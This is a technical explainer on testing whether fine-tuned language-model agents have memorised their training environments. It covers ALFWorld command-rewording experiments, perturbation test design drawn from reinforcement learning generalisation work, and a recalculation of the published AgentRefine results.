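# Testing whether a fine-tuned agent has memorised its training environment

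## What a fine-tuned agent learns from its training environment

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, and repeats this until the task ends. The observation may be text, the output of a software tool or, for a robot, a camera image. Developers often improve such agents by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on trajectories, the recorded observations and actions of successful attempts at similar tasks. Scores in the environment that supplied the recordings usually rise, often by a lot, but it is less clear what the model has learned. It may have learned a way of deciding that works elsewhere too, or links between familiar-looking inputs and the actions that used to follow them. In the second case, a small change to the input, such as a new name for an action, should make the agent fail at a task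 it seemed to have mastered.

### One task in ALFWorld

Much of the argument depends on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores introduced by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020). The agent first reads an instruction prompt. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) gives a typical example, which tells the model to act as an agent in a household and to write a thought followed by an action. It lists nine permitted actions: go to a receptacle, take an object from one, put an object in or on one, open, close, toggle, clean, heat and cool. In the game, a receptacle is anything that holds objects, such as a desk or a fridge. If the game outputs "Nothing happened", the last action was invalid.

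Shridhar and colleagues' project page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, shows a complete short episode. The first observation places the agent in the middle of a room and lists fourteen receptacles, including a bed, a desk and two side tables. The task is to "examine an alarmclock with the desklamp". The agent first enters "go to desk 1", and the game lists ten objects on the desk, including two alarm clocks. The agent then enters "take alarmclock 2 from desk 1". The desk has no lamp, so the agent goes to sidetable 2, which has one, and enters "use desklamp 1". The game then displays "You won!"

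That last command is not among the nine in the prompt above, which uses "toggle" for switching things on. So two published versions of the same game use different names for the same action, a difference a human player would hardly notice.

Almost everything else in the game is very regular. ALFWorld builds its observations from fixed sentence patterns ("You arrive at ... On the ..., you see ...") and its goals from two patterns for each of six task types, such as putting a cleaned or heated object somewhere. The 3,553 training tasks differ in their rooms, objects and object locations but use the same sentence patterns and commands.

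### What the training loss rewards

The agent's policy is the function that leads from what it has read to what it does next. Write h for the history, meaning the instruction and all observations and actions so far. Then π(a | h) is the probability that the agent's next action is a. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that it reproduces the actions of an expert, which may be a person, a stronger model or a hand-written program. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, in the standard way, which in the present notation is

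L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ; θ)

Here aᵢₜ is the expert's action at step t of trajectory i, hᵢₜ is the history at that point, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. If the recordings include the expert's written thoughts, the loss usually counts them in the same way.

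Nothing in this formula refers to the task. Suppose one ALFWorld policy finds the command for moving in the prompt and copies its name, while another simply produces "go to" after any room description. If every recording uses "go to", both policies can give the expert's action the same probability, and then their losses are equal. More generally, when two features of the history always occur together in the recordings, a policy can rely on either one and get the same loss, even if only one of them matters to the task.

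The list of permitted actions is an extreme case. If it is the same in every recording from an environment, it doesn't help predict the next action, and training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring it. The loss also depends on the expert's exact wording rather than the meaning. An agent that puts its probability on "move to desk 1" where the expert wrote "go to desk 1" is penalised as much as one that chooses the wrong piece of furniture.

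This shows only that the loss permits a memorised mapping. Such a mapping is a learned link from surface features of the input to an action, and it fails when those features change but the task stays the same. A pre-trained language model can already follow written instructions to some degree before fine-tuning, and the loss does not require it to lose that ability. Experiments are needed to determine whether the fine-tuned agent relies on a memorised mapping or follows the instructions.

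*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the loss while fine-tuning a model on tool-use recordings with a rigid layout of thought, action and arguments. The loss on the format fell quickly to about 0.04, while the loss on the content was still at 0.54. The paper concludes that the model overfits to the format and so fails to learn the reasoning. The curves support the first claim better than the second, because a fixed layout is easier to predict than a decision and would be expected to reach a low loss first in any case.

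In the older ALFWorld paper, Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on goals written in the game's own sentence patterns, then gave it goals in people's own words, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the patterns lack. In the visual simulator that runs parallel to the text game, success fell from 19% to 8% in rooms known from training and from 10% to 3% in new ones. The agent depended on wording, but it was a small network, built for the game on top of frozen word representations, and had little chance to learn that "chill" means "cool". A current language model already knows such synonyms, so these results are weak evidence of what fine-tuning does to one.

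### Learning from reward instead of recordings

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and training adjusts it according to the reward it receives. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r(τ), where τ is a trajectory the agent produces and r(τ) is the reward for that trajectory, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which uses an expert's histories, reinforcement learning trains the agent on histories that result from its own actions, including its mistakes. Any sequence of actions that completes the task also receives the reward, whether or not an expert would have chosen it.

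Neither difference removes the problem described above. If the environment always calls an action "go to", an agent can collect full reward without reading the list. A later section compares experiments that test whether reinforcement learning still produces agents that cope better with change.

Imitation often comes before reinforcement learning, because an agent that has first imitated an expert at least produces commands the game accepts. When Shridhar and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on an agent that had to write its commands word by word, it made almost no progress. They put the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 in 10⁴⁴.

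### Held-in and held-out environments, and how to score them

An environment is held-in if it supplied some of the agent's training data, even if the test tasks are new, and held-out if it supplied none. The label depends on the agent, so the same game can be held-in for one agent and held-out for another.

ALFWorld's names for its test sets can be misleading, because both sets are held-in for an agent fine-tuned on ALFWorld. The "seen" set has 140 tasks in rooms known from training with the objects rearranged, and the "unseen" set has 134 tasks in new rooms with different furniture and layouts. Testing in the unseen rooms can show whether an agent has learned where things are in particular kitchens, but not whether it depends on the names of the commands or the phrasing of the replies, because those are the same as in training.

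Two scores are common. The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes within a limit on the number of steps. The progress rate gives partial credit. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides most tasks into subgoals and takes the largest fraction of them that the agent has satisfied at any point so far. If the task is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg out, clean it at the sink and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the score from 0 to 0.25.

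The progress rate helps locate a failure, since an agent that stops at 0.5 has probably met something it could not handle at the third subgoal. It is less useful for detecting memorisation, because an agent that opens fridges out of habit gets a quarter of the credit on this task without understanding any of it.

### Test beds and training sets

Three other environments recur in the experiments.

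Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built ScienceWorld (SciWorld), a text environment based on elementary school science, to test whether agents can carry out experiments as well as answer questions about them. It has 30 types of task, such as boiling water, growing a plant or building a circuit, and *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) reports over 200 objects. However, the house always has the same ten rooms, and according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the objects that matter appear in far fewer places than in ALFWorld. An agent that had memorised where these objects usually are would therefore score higher than it should.

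*WebShop* (2022) introduces a simulated shopping site of the same name. The agent gets a written request, searches, clicks through the results and buys something. Its reward depends on how well the purchase matches the request.

LIBERO is a simulator benchmark for robotic object manipulation, presented in *LIBERO* (2023). It includes a program that can generate any number of tasks. The policies tested on it later in this report are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. LIBERO was originally meant for continual imitation learning, in which a robot learns from demonstrations of one task after another, according to *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), a dissertation with a chapter on the benchmark.

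Most of these text agents were fine-tuned on one of three collections of trajectories. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the oldest, AgentInstruct, in *AgentTuning*. They ran GPT-4 on tasks from six environments, with some use of GPT-3.5, and for all but one environment kept only the runs that earned full reward, which left 1,866 trajectories. They then trained models on a mix of these trajectories and ordinary chat data, with the agent data weighted at 0.2, because models trained on agent data alone did worse in held-out environments. The resulting models are called AgentLM.

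Agent-FLAN refers to both a data set and the models trained on it. Chen and colleagues started from much the same sources as AgentInstruct, added tool-use data, and rewrote the rigid thought-and-action layout as natural conversation to keep models from overfitting to the format.

AgentGym, by Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), is a platform with 14 environments and 89 types of task. It comes with two sets of trajectories, one of 6,130 and one of 14,485. Papers also use the name for agents trained on this data.

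| Training set | Size | From ALFWorld | From SciWorld | From WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentInstruct | 1,866 trajectories | 336 | none | 351 |
| Agent-FLAN | 34,440 samples | 672 | none | some |
| AgentGym, larger set | 14,485 trajectories | 2,420 | 2,120 | 3,930 |

ALFWorld is therefore held-in for agents trained on any of the three. SciWorld is held-in only for agents trained on AgentGym's data, so AgentGym and Agent-FLAN can't be compared fairly on it.

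### The claim, and why a high score does not settle it

Fu, He and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AgentRefine* that agents trained in the test environment "simply memorize the mapping between observation and action", and that a very small change could make them ineffective. A page later, they more tentatively called memorising "key-value pairs" of observations and actions "one possible reason" for poor results in held-out environments. They tested this by rewording ALFWorld's commands, and the scores of agents that had trained in ALFWorld fell sharply.

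The weaker version of the claim is that memorised mappings contribute to the agents' failures elsewhere. The stronger version, which adds the word "simply", is that the agents have learned nothing else. Evidence for the weaker version is not yet evidence for the stronger one. It is also a little odd that a main example is Agent-FLAN, since its designers had set out to prevent overfitting to a format.

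Zeng and colleagues had interpreted similar gains in the opposite way. After fine-tuning, their models made fewer elementary mistakes, such as malformed output, repetition and refusals to answer. They took this as a sign that training had brought out an ability the model already had, rather than causing the model to overfit. But a model that had memorised the accepted format would also stop producing malformed output, so this observation does not distinguish between the two accounts either.

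Held-in scores can also fail to show whether an agent has memorised its environment. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Agent-FLAN's data completed 67.2% of ALFWorld tasks, against 22.4% for a general instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. If the fine-tuned agent reads the list of commands and works out which one it needs, it will write "go to desk 1". If it instead writes "go to" because those words always came next in training, it will produce the same command and get the same reply from the game. Two agents that agree in this way at every step get the same score, so the score is no evidence for either explanation.

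Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this point in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. When the training recordings and the test come from the same environment with the same interface (the names, formats and descriptions through which it offers its actions), an agent can score higher by learning what the tools do, by learning surface patterns in how they are used, or both. It is not possible to tell from the score how much each contributed.

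Ordinary scores can rule out only the crudest kind of memorisation, which is reciting fixed sequences of commands. Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of their agent that received only its own past actions and no observations, and it completed no tasks. Fixed sequences fail in ALFWorld because the objects move from one task to the next. However, an agent that has learned a mapping from observations to actions can succeed by picking the object's name and place out of the latest reply and fitting them into a familiar command. This works as long as the replies and commands keep their form. To tell such an agent from one that reads its instructions, a tester has to change the form of the replies and commands while keeping the task the same.

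## Deciding what would count as memorisation

"Memorised" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a change to the environment that exposes one can fail to expose another. Before making a change, a tester should therefore decide which kind they suspect, what an agent of that kind would do after the change, and what else could cause the same drop in score.

### Three kinds of memorisation

In verbatim replay, the agent produces a fixed sequence of actions, whatever the environment returns. Such a policy is open-loop, unlike a closed-loop policy, where each action depends on what the agent has just observed. An agent replaying a sequence should issue the same commands in the same order even after one fails, so almost any disturbance will ruin the episode.

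An agent that has memorised a mapping from a surface feature to an action still responds to the observation, and it can handle any disturbance that leaves that feature unchanged. When the feature no longer indicates the right action, the agent should keep taking the action that used to go with it. An agent that merely finds the task confusing would make more varied mistakes.

A habit of form affects only how the agent writes its actions. For example, the agent correctly decides to move to the desk, but enters "go to desk 1" although the command is now "navigate to". Gu and colleagues observed trained agents doing this even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. An agent with only this problem has not simply memorised its environment, even if its score drops to zero.

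### Designs from early deep reinforcement learning

The main tests for memorisation come from work on video games in the late 2010s, in which neural networks learned to play from the screen image and the score.

In the Atari 2600 games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a common test bed, each game always started in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by replaying a good sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program called the Brute, which stores every history it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

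Machado and colleagues' remedy was "sticky actions". At each step, with a probability of 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the game Asterix, this reduced the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, while the average score of DQN, a neural-network agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Other researchers had randomised the start of each game, either by adding a random number of idle steps or by using a position from a human's game. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well under random starts, because everything after the start remains predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, uses sticky actions by default.

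Sticky actions can expose agents that replay a fixed sequence of actions, but they can miss agents that have memorised more flexibly. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on small mazes and tested them on separate ones. After training on only ten mazes of the simplest type, the agents earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on those ten and, on average, less than zero on new ones. Scores on the training mazes stayed high even when the researchers added sticky actions or random starting positions. Agents could even learn 1,000 mazes in which each object's reward was positive or negative at random, so there was no general rule to learn.

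Their explanation is that sticky actions change the situation only slightly, and that networks built for images respond similarly to similar images. So performing well despite a small disturbance does not show that an agent generalises. To test that, the disturbance has to break the specific link that the tester suspects the agent has memorised.

Zhang and colleagues recommended keeping training and test levels separate, and other researchers soon built games for this purpose. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right. A program can generate any number of levels. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement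 Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Agents that always met the levels in the same order during training became competent at the first several, but testing them with a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

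New levels still share the generator's regularities, just as ALFWorld's "unseen" rooms share the game's sentence patterns. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents avoided obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They had learned to move right, which had worked as well in training as looking for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

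Langosco and colleagues counted failures of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which it competently reaches the end of the level but misses the coin. The distinction is just as useful for a language-model agent, because issuing malformed commands and competently going to the wrong cupboard get the same score but suggest different causes.

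They also worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Without that rate, accidental hits can be mistaken for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

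Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that depend on irrelevant parts of the image. In their example, the game Sonic the Hedgehog, the timer and scoreboard change as the player advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target reward in training. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

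To study the effect in isolation, they kept the rules, actions and rewards of an environment fixed and changed only the way it presents its state. They write the observation of a state s as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) holds the features that matter, g_θ(s) holds irrelevant features that differ between variants θ, and h combines the two into what the agent sees. (This h is unrelated to the history h of the previous section.) A policy that depends only on f(s) earns the same reward in every variant, so if the reward varies with θ, the policy must be using irrelevant features.

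### Two families of test

The agent should take a different route when the coin moves, but it should behave the same when the background in Sonic changes. Tests of language models make the same distinction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method that borrows from a branch of software testing in which the tester compares a program's outputs before and after a known change to the input. The model's answer should stay the same in an invariance test and change in a specified way in a directional expectation test.

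For agents, the counterparts are meaning-preserving and answer-changing changes. After a meaning-preserving change, the same underlying action is still right, though its name may be new. Let T(h) be the changed version of a history h, and let σ(a) be the new form of action a. Then the policy should satisfy

π(σ(a) | T(h)) ≈ π(a | h)

If the commands keep their names, σ(a) is a. When a change makes a different action b correct, the agent should choose b where it used to choose a.

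A bad policy can pass a meaning-preserving test or an answer-changing test when either is used alone. The simplest way to pass a meaning-preserving test is to ignore whatever has changed. An agent that always runs to the right will behave the same if the coin turns blue, so it will look robust. An agent that breaks down at any unfamiliar input can pass an answer-changing test if the test requires only that it stop its old behaviour. The tester therefore has to specify the new correct action and check that the agent takes it.

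Even a directional test can be too lenient. One of CheckList's tests adds "You are lame." to tweets about airlines. It counts a failure only if the predicted sentiment becomes more positive, so a model that gave every tweet the same rating would pass.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran two tests that show why both families are necessary. The models had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Replacing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, while replacing it in only one should make the questions different. The language model BERT failed 11.8% of cases when the name was replaced in both questions and 35.1% when it was replaced in one. A related model, RoBERTa, failed 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test data, and a tester who tried only the first change would have missed the higher failure rates on the second.

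### A worked example

A text game might have two tasks, "fetch the cup" and "fetch the book". Each episode starts in the hall, with an observation such as "On the shelf is a cup. On the table is a book." The action list consists of "go to [place]", "take [object]" and "report missing". In every training recording, the cup is on the shelf and the book is on the table.

A lookup policy has learned three links. The word "cup" in the instruction leads to "go to shelf", "book" leads to "go to table", and arriving anywhere leads to "take" plus the requested object. A rule-following policy finds the requested object in the observation, picks the listed command for moving to it and then the one for taking it. If the object is nowhere, it picks the command for reporting this. Both policies complete every training task, with identical commands. (Verbatim replay would fail half the tasks, since one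 fixed sequence cannot fetch both objects.)

The table adds a third policy, which decides as the rule-following policy does but has a habit of form: it always writes "go to".

| Change | Right actions for "fetch the cup" | Lookup policy | Rule-following policy | Policy with a habit of form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go to" renamed "walk to" | "walk to shelf", "take cup" | Enters "go to shelf" and fails | Succeeds | Enters "go to shelf" and fails |
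| Cup and book change places | "go to table", "take cup" | Goes to the shelf, tries to take the cup and fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Cup removed | "report missing" | Goes to the shelf, tries to take the cup and fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| New house, cup on a windowsill | "go to windowsill", "take cup" | Enters "go to shelf" and fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Renaming the command is the only meaning-preserving change here. It can't distinguish the lookup policy from the policy that always writes "go to", because both enter the same invalid command. Moving the cup does distinguish them, but a tester who only moved the cup would conclude that nothing was wrong with the second policy.

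Removing the cup also prevents an agent from finding it by luck, as it might if the cup were only moved and the agent wandered about. The new house is the most realistic of the four tests but the hardest to interpret, because several things differ at once and a failure doesn't show which of them was responsible.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) reports similar experiments with real neural networks. In one, the agent walks up a T-shaped corridor to a reward at the left or right end. One agent had trained only in mazes where a sand floor went with a reward on the left and a grass floor with a reward on the right. Another had trained on all four combinations. In mazes with the usual pairing, both chose the correct end at least 98% of the time. The researchers then varied the position of the reward independently of the floor. With the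 reward on the left, the agent trained on all four combinations still went left with a probability of 0.996, but the other did so with a probability of only 0.536, because it was following the floor.

Memorisation can also be a matter of degree. In a square room, an agent that had trained only with rewards in the southern quadrant collected those rewards 98.6% of the time. Its success rate was 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north, the quadrant farthest from its training. These results fall between those of a lookup table, which would have scored close to zero outside the south, and those of a general rule, which would have done equally well in every quadrant.

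Sometimes the success rate doesn't reveal a habit. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in rooms where the door to the reward was always closed, so it had to fetch a key first. When the door was open, the agent still fetched the key before reaching the reward, so the habit was visible only in the record of its actions.

### Other explanations for a drop

An agent's score can fall after a small change to the task for reasons other than memorisation. The changed task may be harder, for example because a new command name is ambiguous or a moved object is farther away. If so, a comparable model without the fine-tuning should lose about as much as the fine-tuned agent. If the cause is a memorised mapping, the drop should occur mainly in the fine-tuned agent, which had the chance to learn it.

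Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's general ability to follow written instructions. The agent would then disregard the new list of actions even if it had not memorised the old one. In that case, its errors should vary, and it should have trouble with new instructions of any kind, including those in held-out environments. An agent that had memorised the mapping should produce the old command in particular. One simple check is to add a harmless instruction to the unchanged environment, for example that every thought should end with a certain word. The two problems can occur together, though.

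A third possibility is that one early error derails an otherwise sound agent. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study how tool-using agents cope with changed conditions, explain that a change at one step alters what the environment returns, and this reply becomes part of the history on which every later decision depends. Small differences in accuracy per step also add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 steps, any error makes the task fail and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with a probability of 0.99 completes 82% of its tasks. At 0.95 per step, it completes 36%.

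If an early error caused the failure, the agent should recover when the tester corrects that one step and lets the episode continue. An agent with a memorised mapping should repeat the mistake the next time the changed feature appears. Déletang and colleagues used a similar intervention for a different purpose. Their agents saw a cue at the start of a wide corridor and had to turn left or right at its end. Halfway along, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall. An agent with internal memory still turned the correct way 99.6% of the time. An agent without internal memory had been using the nearest wall as a reminder of the cue, and after the push it turned the correct way in 10.7% of cases for one cue and 0.4% for the other.

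More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A renamed command may be slightly harder for every model to use and also conflict with the fine-tuned agent's habit of using the old name. In that case, only the difference between the fine-tuned agent and the untrained control counts as evidence of memorisation.

### Which part of the input to change

A language-model agent's input has at least four parts that a tester can change separately. The instruction sets the task, the action list describes the available commands, the observation describes the situation, and feedback gives the result of the agent's last action. Feedback arrives as part of the observation, but it is worth testing separately because an agent may read descriptions of a room carefully and still ignore an error message. The fetching game gives an example of each change.

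| Part of the input | Meaning-preserving change | Answer-changing change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "fetch the cup" becomes "bring me the cup" | "fetch the cup" becomes "fetch the book" |
| Action list | "go to" becomes "walk to" | The description of "take" now forbids its use, and a new command, "lift", picks things up |
| Observation | "On the shelf is a cup" becomes "A cup stands on the shelf" | The cup is on the table |
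| Feedback | "Nothing happened" becomes "Invalid command" | After "go to shelf", the reply is that the cup has moved to the table |

Lv and colleagues use a similar division into user queries, tools and observations, with feedback included in the observations. They add a fourth category, a change of domain, in which everything changes together but the underlying structure of the problem stays the same. For tools, they distinguish between renaming a tool without changing its function, changing the documented behaviour of a tool that keeps its name, and rearranging the dependencies between tools.

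Many tests of language-model agents change only the action list. Gu and colleagues renamed the actions and left the tasks and observations unchanged, and Fu and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's commands. Such tests can miss a policy that depends on the phrasing of observations. Suppose an agent in the fetching game reads the action list properly but finds the cup by copying whichever word stands between "On the" and "is a cup". It would cope with a renamed command, a moved cup or a new house, and fail only when the observation was reworded, for example to "A cup stands on the shelf".

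A drop in performance after the commands change is direct evidence about the form of the agent's actions, but only indirect evidence that its choices depend on the wording of what it observes.

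## Rewording the list of actions: the ALFWorld experiment

Fu and colleagues tested whether agents had memorised ALFWorld by changing the wording of its commands while keeping its rooms, objects and goals the same.

### Four rewordings and one retraining

Fu and colleagues compared four versions of LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's "unseen" rooms, with a limit of 30 steps per task. Two versions were trained on ALFWorld recordings, one as part of AgentGym's data and the other as part of Agent-FLAN's. The third, AgentRefine, was trained on invented trajectories in which an agent makes mistakes and corrects them, and on nothing from ALFWorld. The control was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the general instruction-tuned model, without further training.

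Each new command had to keep the meaning of the original but use different words, or the same words in a different order. In the list of actions, {obj} stands for an object and {recep} for a receptacle. The researchers adjusted the game to accept the new commands.

| What changed | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, heating and cooling | clean {obj} with {recep} (likewise heat and cool) | clean {obj} using {recep} (likewise heat and cool) |
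| Moving | go to {recep} | move to {recep} |
| Picking up | take {obj} from {recep} | from {recep} take {obj} |
| Labels | countertop 1 | countertop1 |

They also changed the worked examples in the prompt, which they left alone in all their other experiments. Xia and colleagues, who later ran their own agents on the same changes, revised the examples too. If the examples used the new commands, an agent could see the correct wording in the list and also see it being used. That makes a failure harder to excuse, but it also makes a success weaker evidence that the agent read the list, because it could have copied the example.

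For the fifth "perturbation", the researchers left the input unchanged but removed the ALFWorld recordings from the training data, then retrained and tested the agents. AgentRefine and the untrained control had no such recordings to remove, and their scores in this condition are identical to their original ones.

The table gives the success rates in percent. The row of means is a recalculation that covers only the four rewordings.

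| Condition | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "using" for "with" | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "move to" for "go to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "from ... take ..." | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Labels without a space | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Mean of the four rewordings | 20.9 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 50.4 |
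| No ALFWorld training data | 22.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 44.8 |

### Recalculating the averages

The published averages are 36.3% for AgentGym and 36.9% for Agent-FLAN. These are means of six numbers, because they include the original score and the score after retraining as well as the four rewordings. For Agent-FLAN:

(67.2 + 21.6 + 51.4 + 27.6 + 52.2 + 1.5) / 6 = 36.9

Neither of the extra numbers belongs in an average that is meant to describe the effect of rewording. Without them, the calculation is

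(21.6 + 51.4 + 27.6 + 52.2) / 4 = 38.2

The correction makes little difference to the averages, because the original score had raised them about as much as the retrained score had lowered them. Averaged over the four rewordings, AgentGym falls by 24.4 percentage points, compared with the 25.6 Fu and colleagues reported, and Agent-FLAN falls by 29.0 instead of 30.4. The untrained control loses 1.5 points. AgentRefine gains 5.6 points instead of the published 3.7, though this gain may partly be sampling error.

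The correction matters more for the spread of the scores. The paper cites standard deviations close to 20 points as a sign that the two agents are fragile. Much of that spread comes from including the highest and lowest scores, neither of which involved a rewording. Over the four rewordings alone, the standard deviation is 8.8 points for AgentGym, 15.9 for Agent-FLAN and 3.8 for AgentRefine.

The retraining does show that nearly all of the two agents' ability in ALFWorld came from the ALFWorld recordings, since Agent-FLAN trained without them completed only 2 of the 134 tasks. It can't show whether the agents had learned a general method or memorised a mapping, because removing the recordings would eliminate either one.

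### Does the fall point to memorisation?

The untrained control lost only 1.5 points on the reworded commands, so a general increase in difficulty doesn't explain about 23 points of AgentGym's fall and 27 of Agent-FLAN's. The control started at just 22.4%, which limited how far it could fall, but its proportional loss was also much smaller: 7% of its original score, compared with 39% for AgentGym and 43% for Agent-FLAN. AgentRefine started at 44.8% and lost nothing. The untuned LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, also tested in the paper, would have been a closer control because it completed 67.2% of the original tasks, exactly as many as the small Agent-FLAN model. Running it on the reworded commands would have shown whether a model with the same starting score, but no fine-tuning on ALFWorld recordings, falls as far.

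The control also has a different training history. Fu and colleagues mostly fine-tuned LLaMA-3 base models, which have had no general training in following instructions, whereas LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct has had a lot of it, along with reinforcement learning. The control may therefore have coped with the new list, where the other two agents failed, because it was better at following instructions generally. AgentRefine seems to count against this explanation, but it was trained on many invented environments, each with its own list of actions, and this could have taught it to read such lists.

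AgentRefine's steady scores are weaker evidence for another of the paper's conclusions, that AgentRefine "learns decision-making capabilities rather than just simple memorization". AgentRefine never trained in ALFWorld, so it had no memorised ALFWorld commands to lose. The untrained control's scores were nearly as steady, and that doesn't show that it had learned to make good decisions. A fair test would reword the commands of the environments AgentRefine trained on.

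The two agents trained on ALFWorld kept part of their lead over the control after the rewording. Agent-FLAN completed 38.2% of the tasks and AgentGym 37.5%, compared with 20.9% for the control. Agent-FLAN's lead fell from 44.8 points under the original wording to 17.3, which is 39% of its original size. AgentGym kept 42% of its lead.

The retrained agents allow another estimate. The ALFWorld recordings raised Agent-FLAN's score from 1.5% to 67.2%. If an agent without these recordings would also score 1.5% on the reworded game, which the researchers did not test, then the recordings still add 36.7 points after rewording, or 56% of the original gain. The same calculation for AgentGym also gives 56%. Both estimates are rough, but both are inconsistent with the stronger claim that the agents learned only a memorised mapping.

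The reordered "take" command gives the clearest evidence of this. Every ALFWorld task requires the agent to pick something up, and the game rejects the old word order in the failed run that Fu and colleagues print. If the game always rejects it, Agent-FLAN must have produced commands such as "from countertop 1 take tomato 1" in each of the 37 tasks it completed under this change, although that form never appeared in its ALFWorld recordings. So it could sometimes use the new command, though far less reliably than the old one.

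### Where the agents got stuck

Replacing "with" by "using" caused the largest fall of the four changes, although it looks the most trivial. Agent-FLAN went from 90 completed tasks to 29, even though many of the tasks don't involve the reworded commands. According to Shridhar and colleagues, only 75 of the 134 tasks require the agent to clean, heat or cool something. If the change had no effect on the other 59, Agent-FLAN stopped completing at least 61 of those 75.

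This would mean that the agent had originally completed at least 61 of the 75 tasks with cleaning, heating or cooling, and at most 29 of the other 59. That is plausible. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task type. In the same unseen rooms of the text game, those agents completed between 74% and 91% of the cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, but only 39% to 65% of the other types. A tester can check this by scoring the two groups of tasks separately. If the score also falls on tasks that never use the reworded command, the new list has disrupted the agent more generally.

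The average of the four changes therefore mixes a change that can directly affect just over half of the tasks with others that affect all of them. It also hides how much the result depends on which change the tester chooses. Someone who had only renamed "go to", the most obvious candidate, would have found falls of 12.7 points for AgentGym and 15.8 for Agent-FLAN, about half the average. These falls may be smaller because an agent moves many times in each task, so once it has used "move to" successfully, its own history contains an example to copy. It usually needs to clean or heat something only once. Another possible reason is that "clean egg 1 using" begins with the same words as the old command, so the agent is already halfway through a familiar phrase when it reaches the changed word.

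The progress rate, which gives partial credit for subgoals, helps to locate the failures. Let S be the success rate and P the progress rate, both as fractions. If every completed task has a progress rate of 1, the average progress on the failed tasks is

(P − S) / (1 − S)

When "using" replaced "with", Agent-FLAN had a success rate of 0.216 and a progress rate of 0.588, so it got 47% of the way on average in the tasks it failed. When the "take" command was reordered, it got 36% of the way. The figures for AgentGym were 42% and 31%, respectively. Both agents got less far with the reordered "take", as one would expect if the reworded command was the obstacle, because an agent has to pick up an egg before it can clean it. In the egg task of Ma and colleagues, an agent that fails at the cleaning stops at 50%.

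The same calculation suggests that the agents sometimes used "move to" correctly. Agent-FLAN made 41% progress on the tasks it failed under that change, compared with 38% on those it failed under the original wording. An agent that could not move at all would have made almost no progress.

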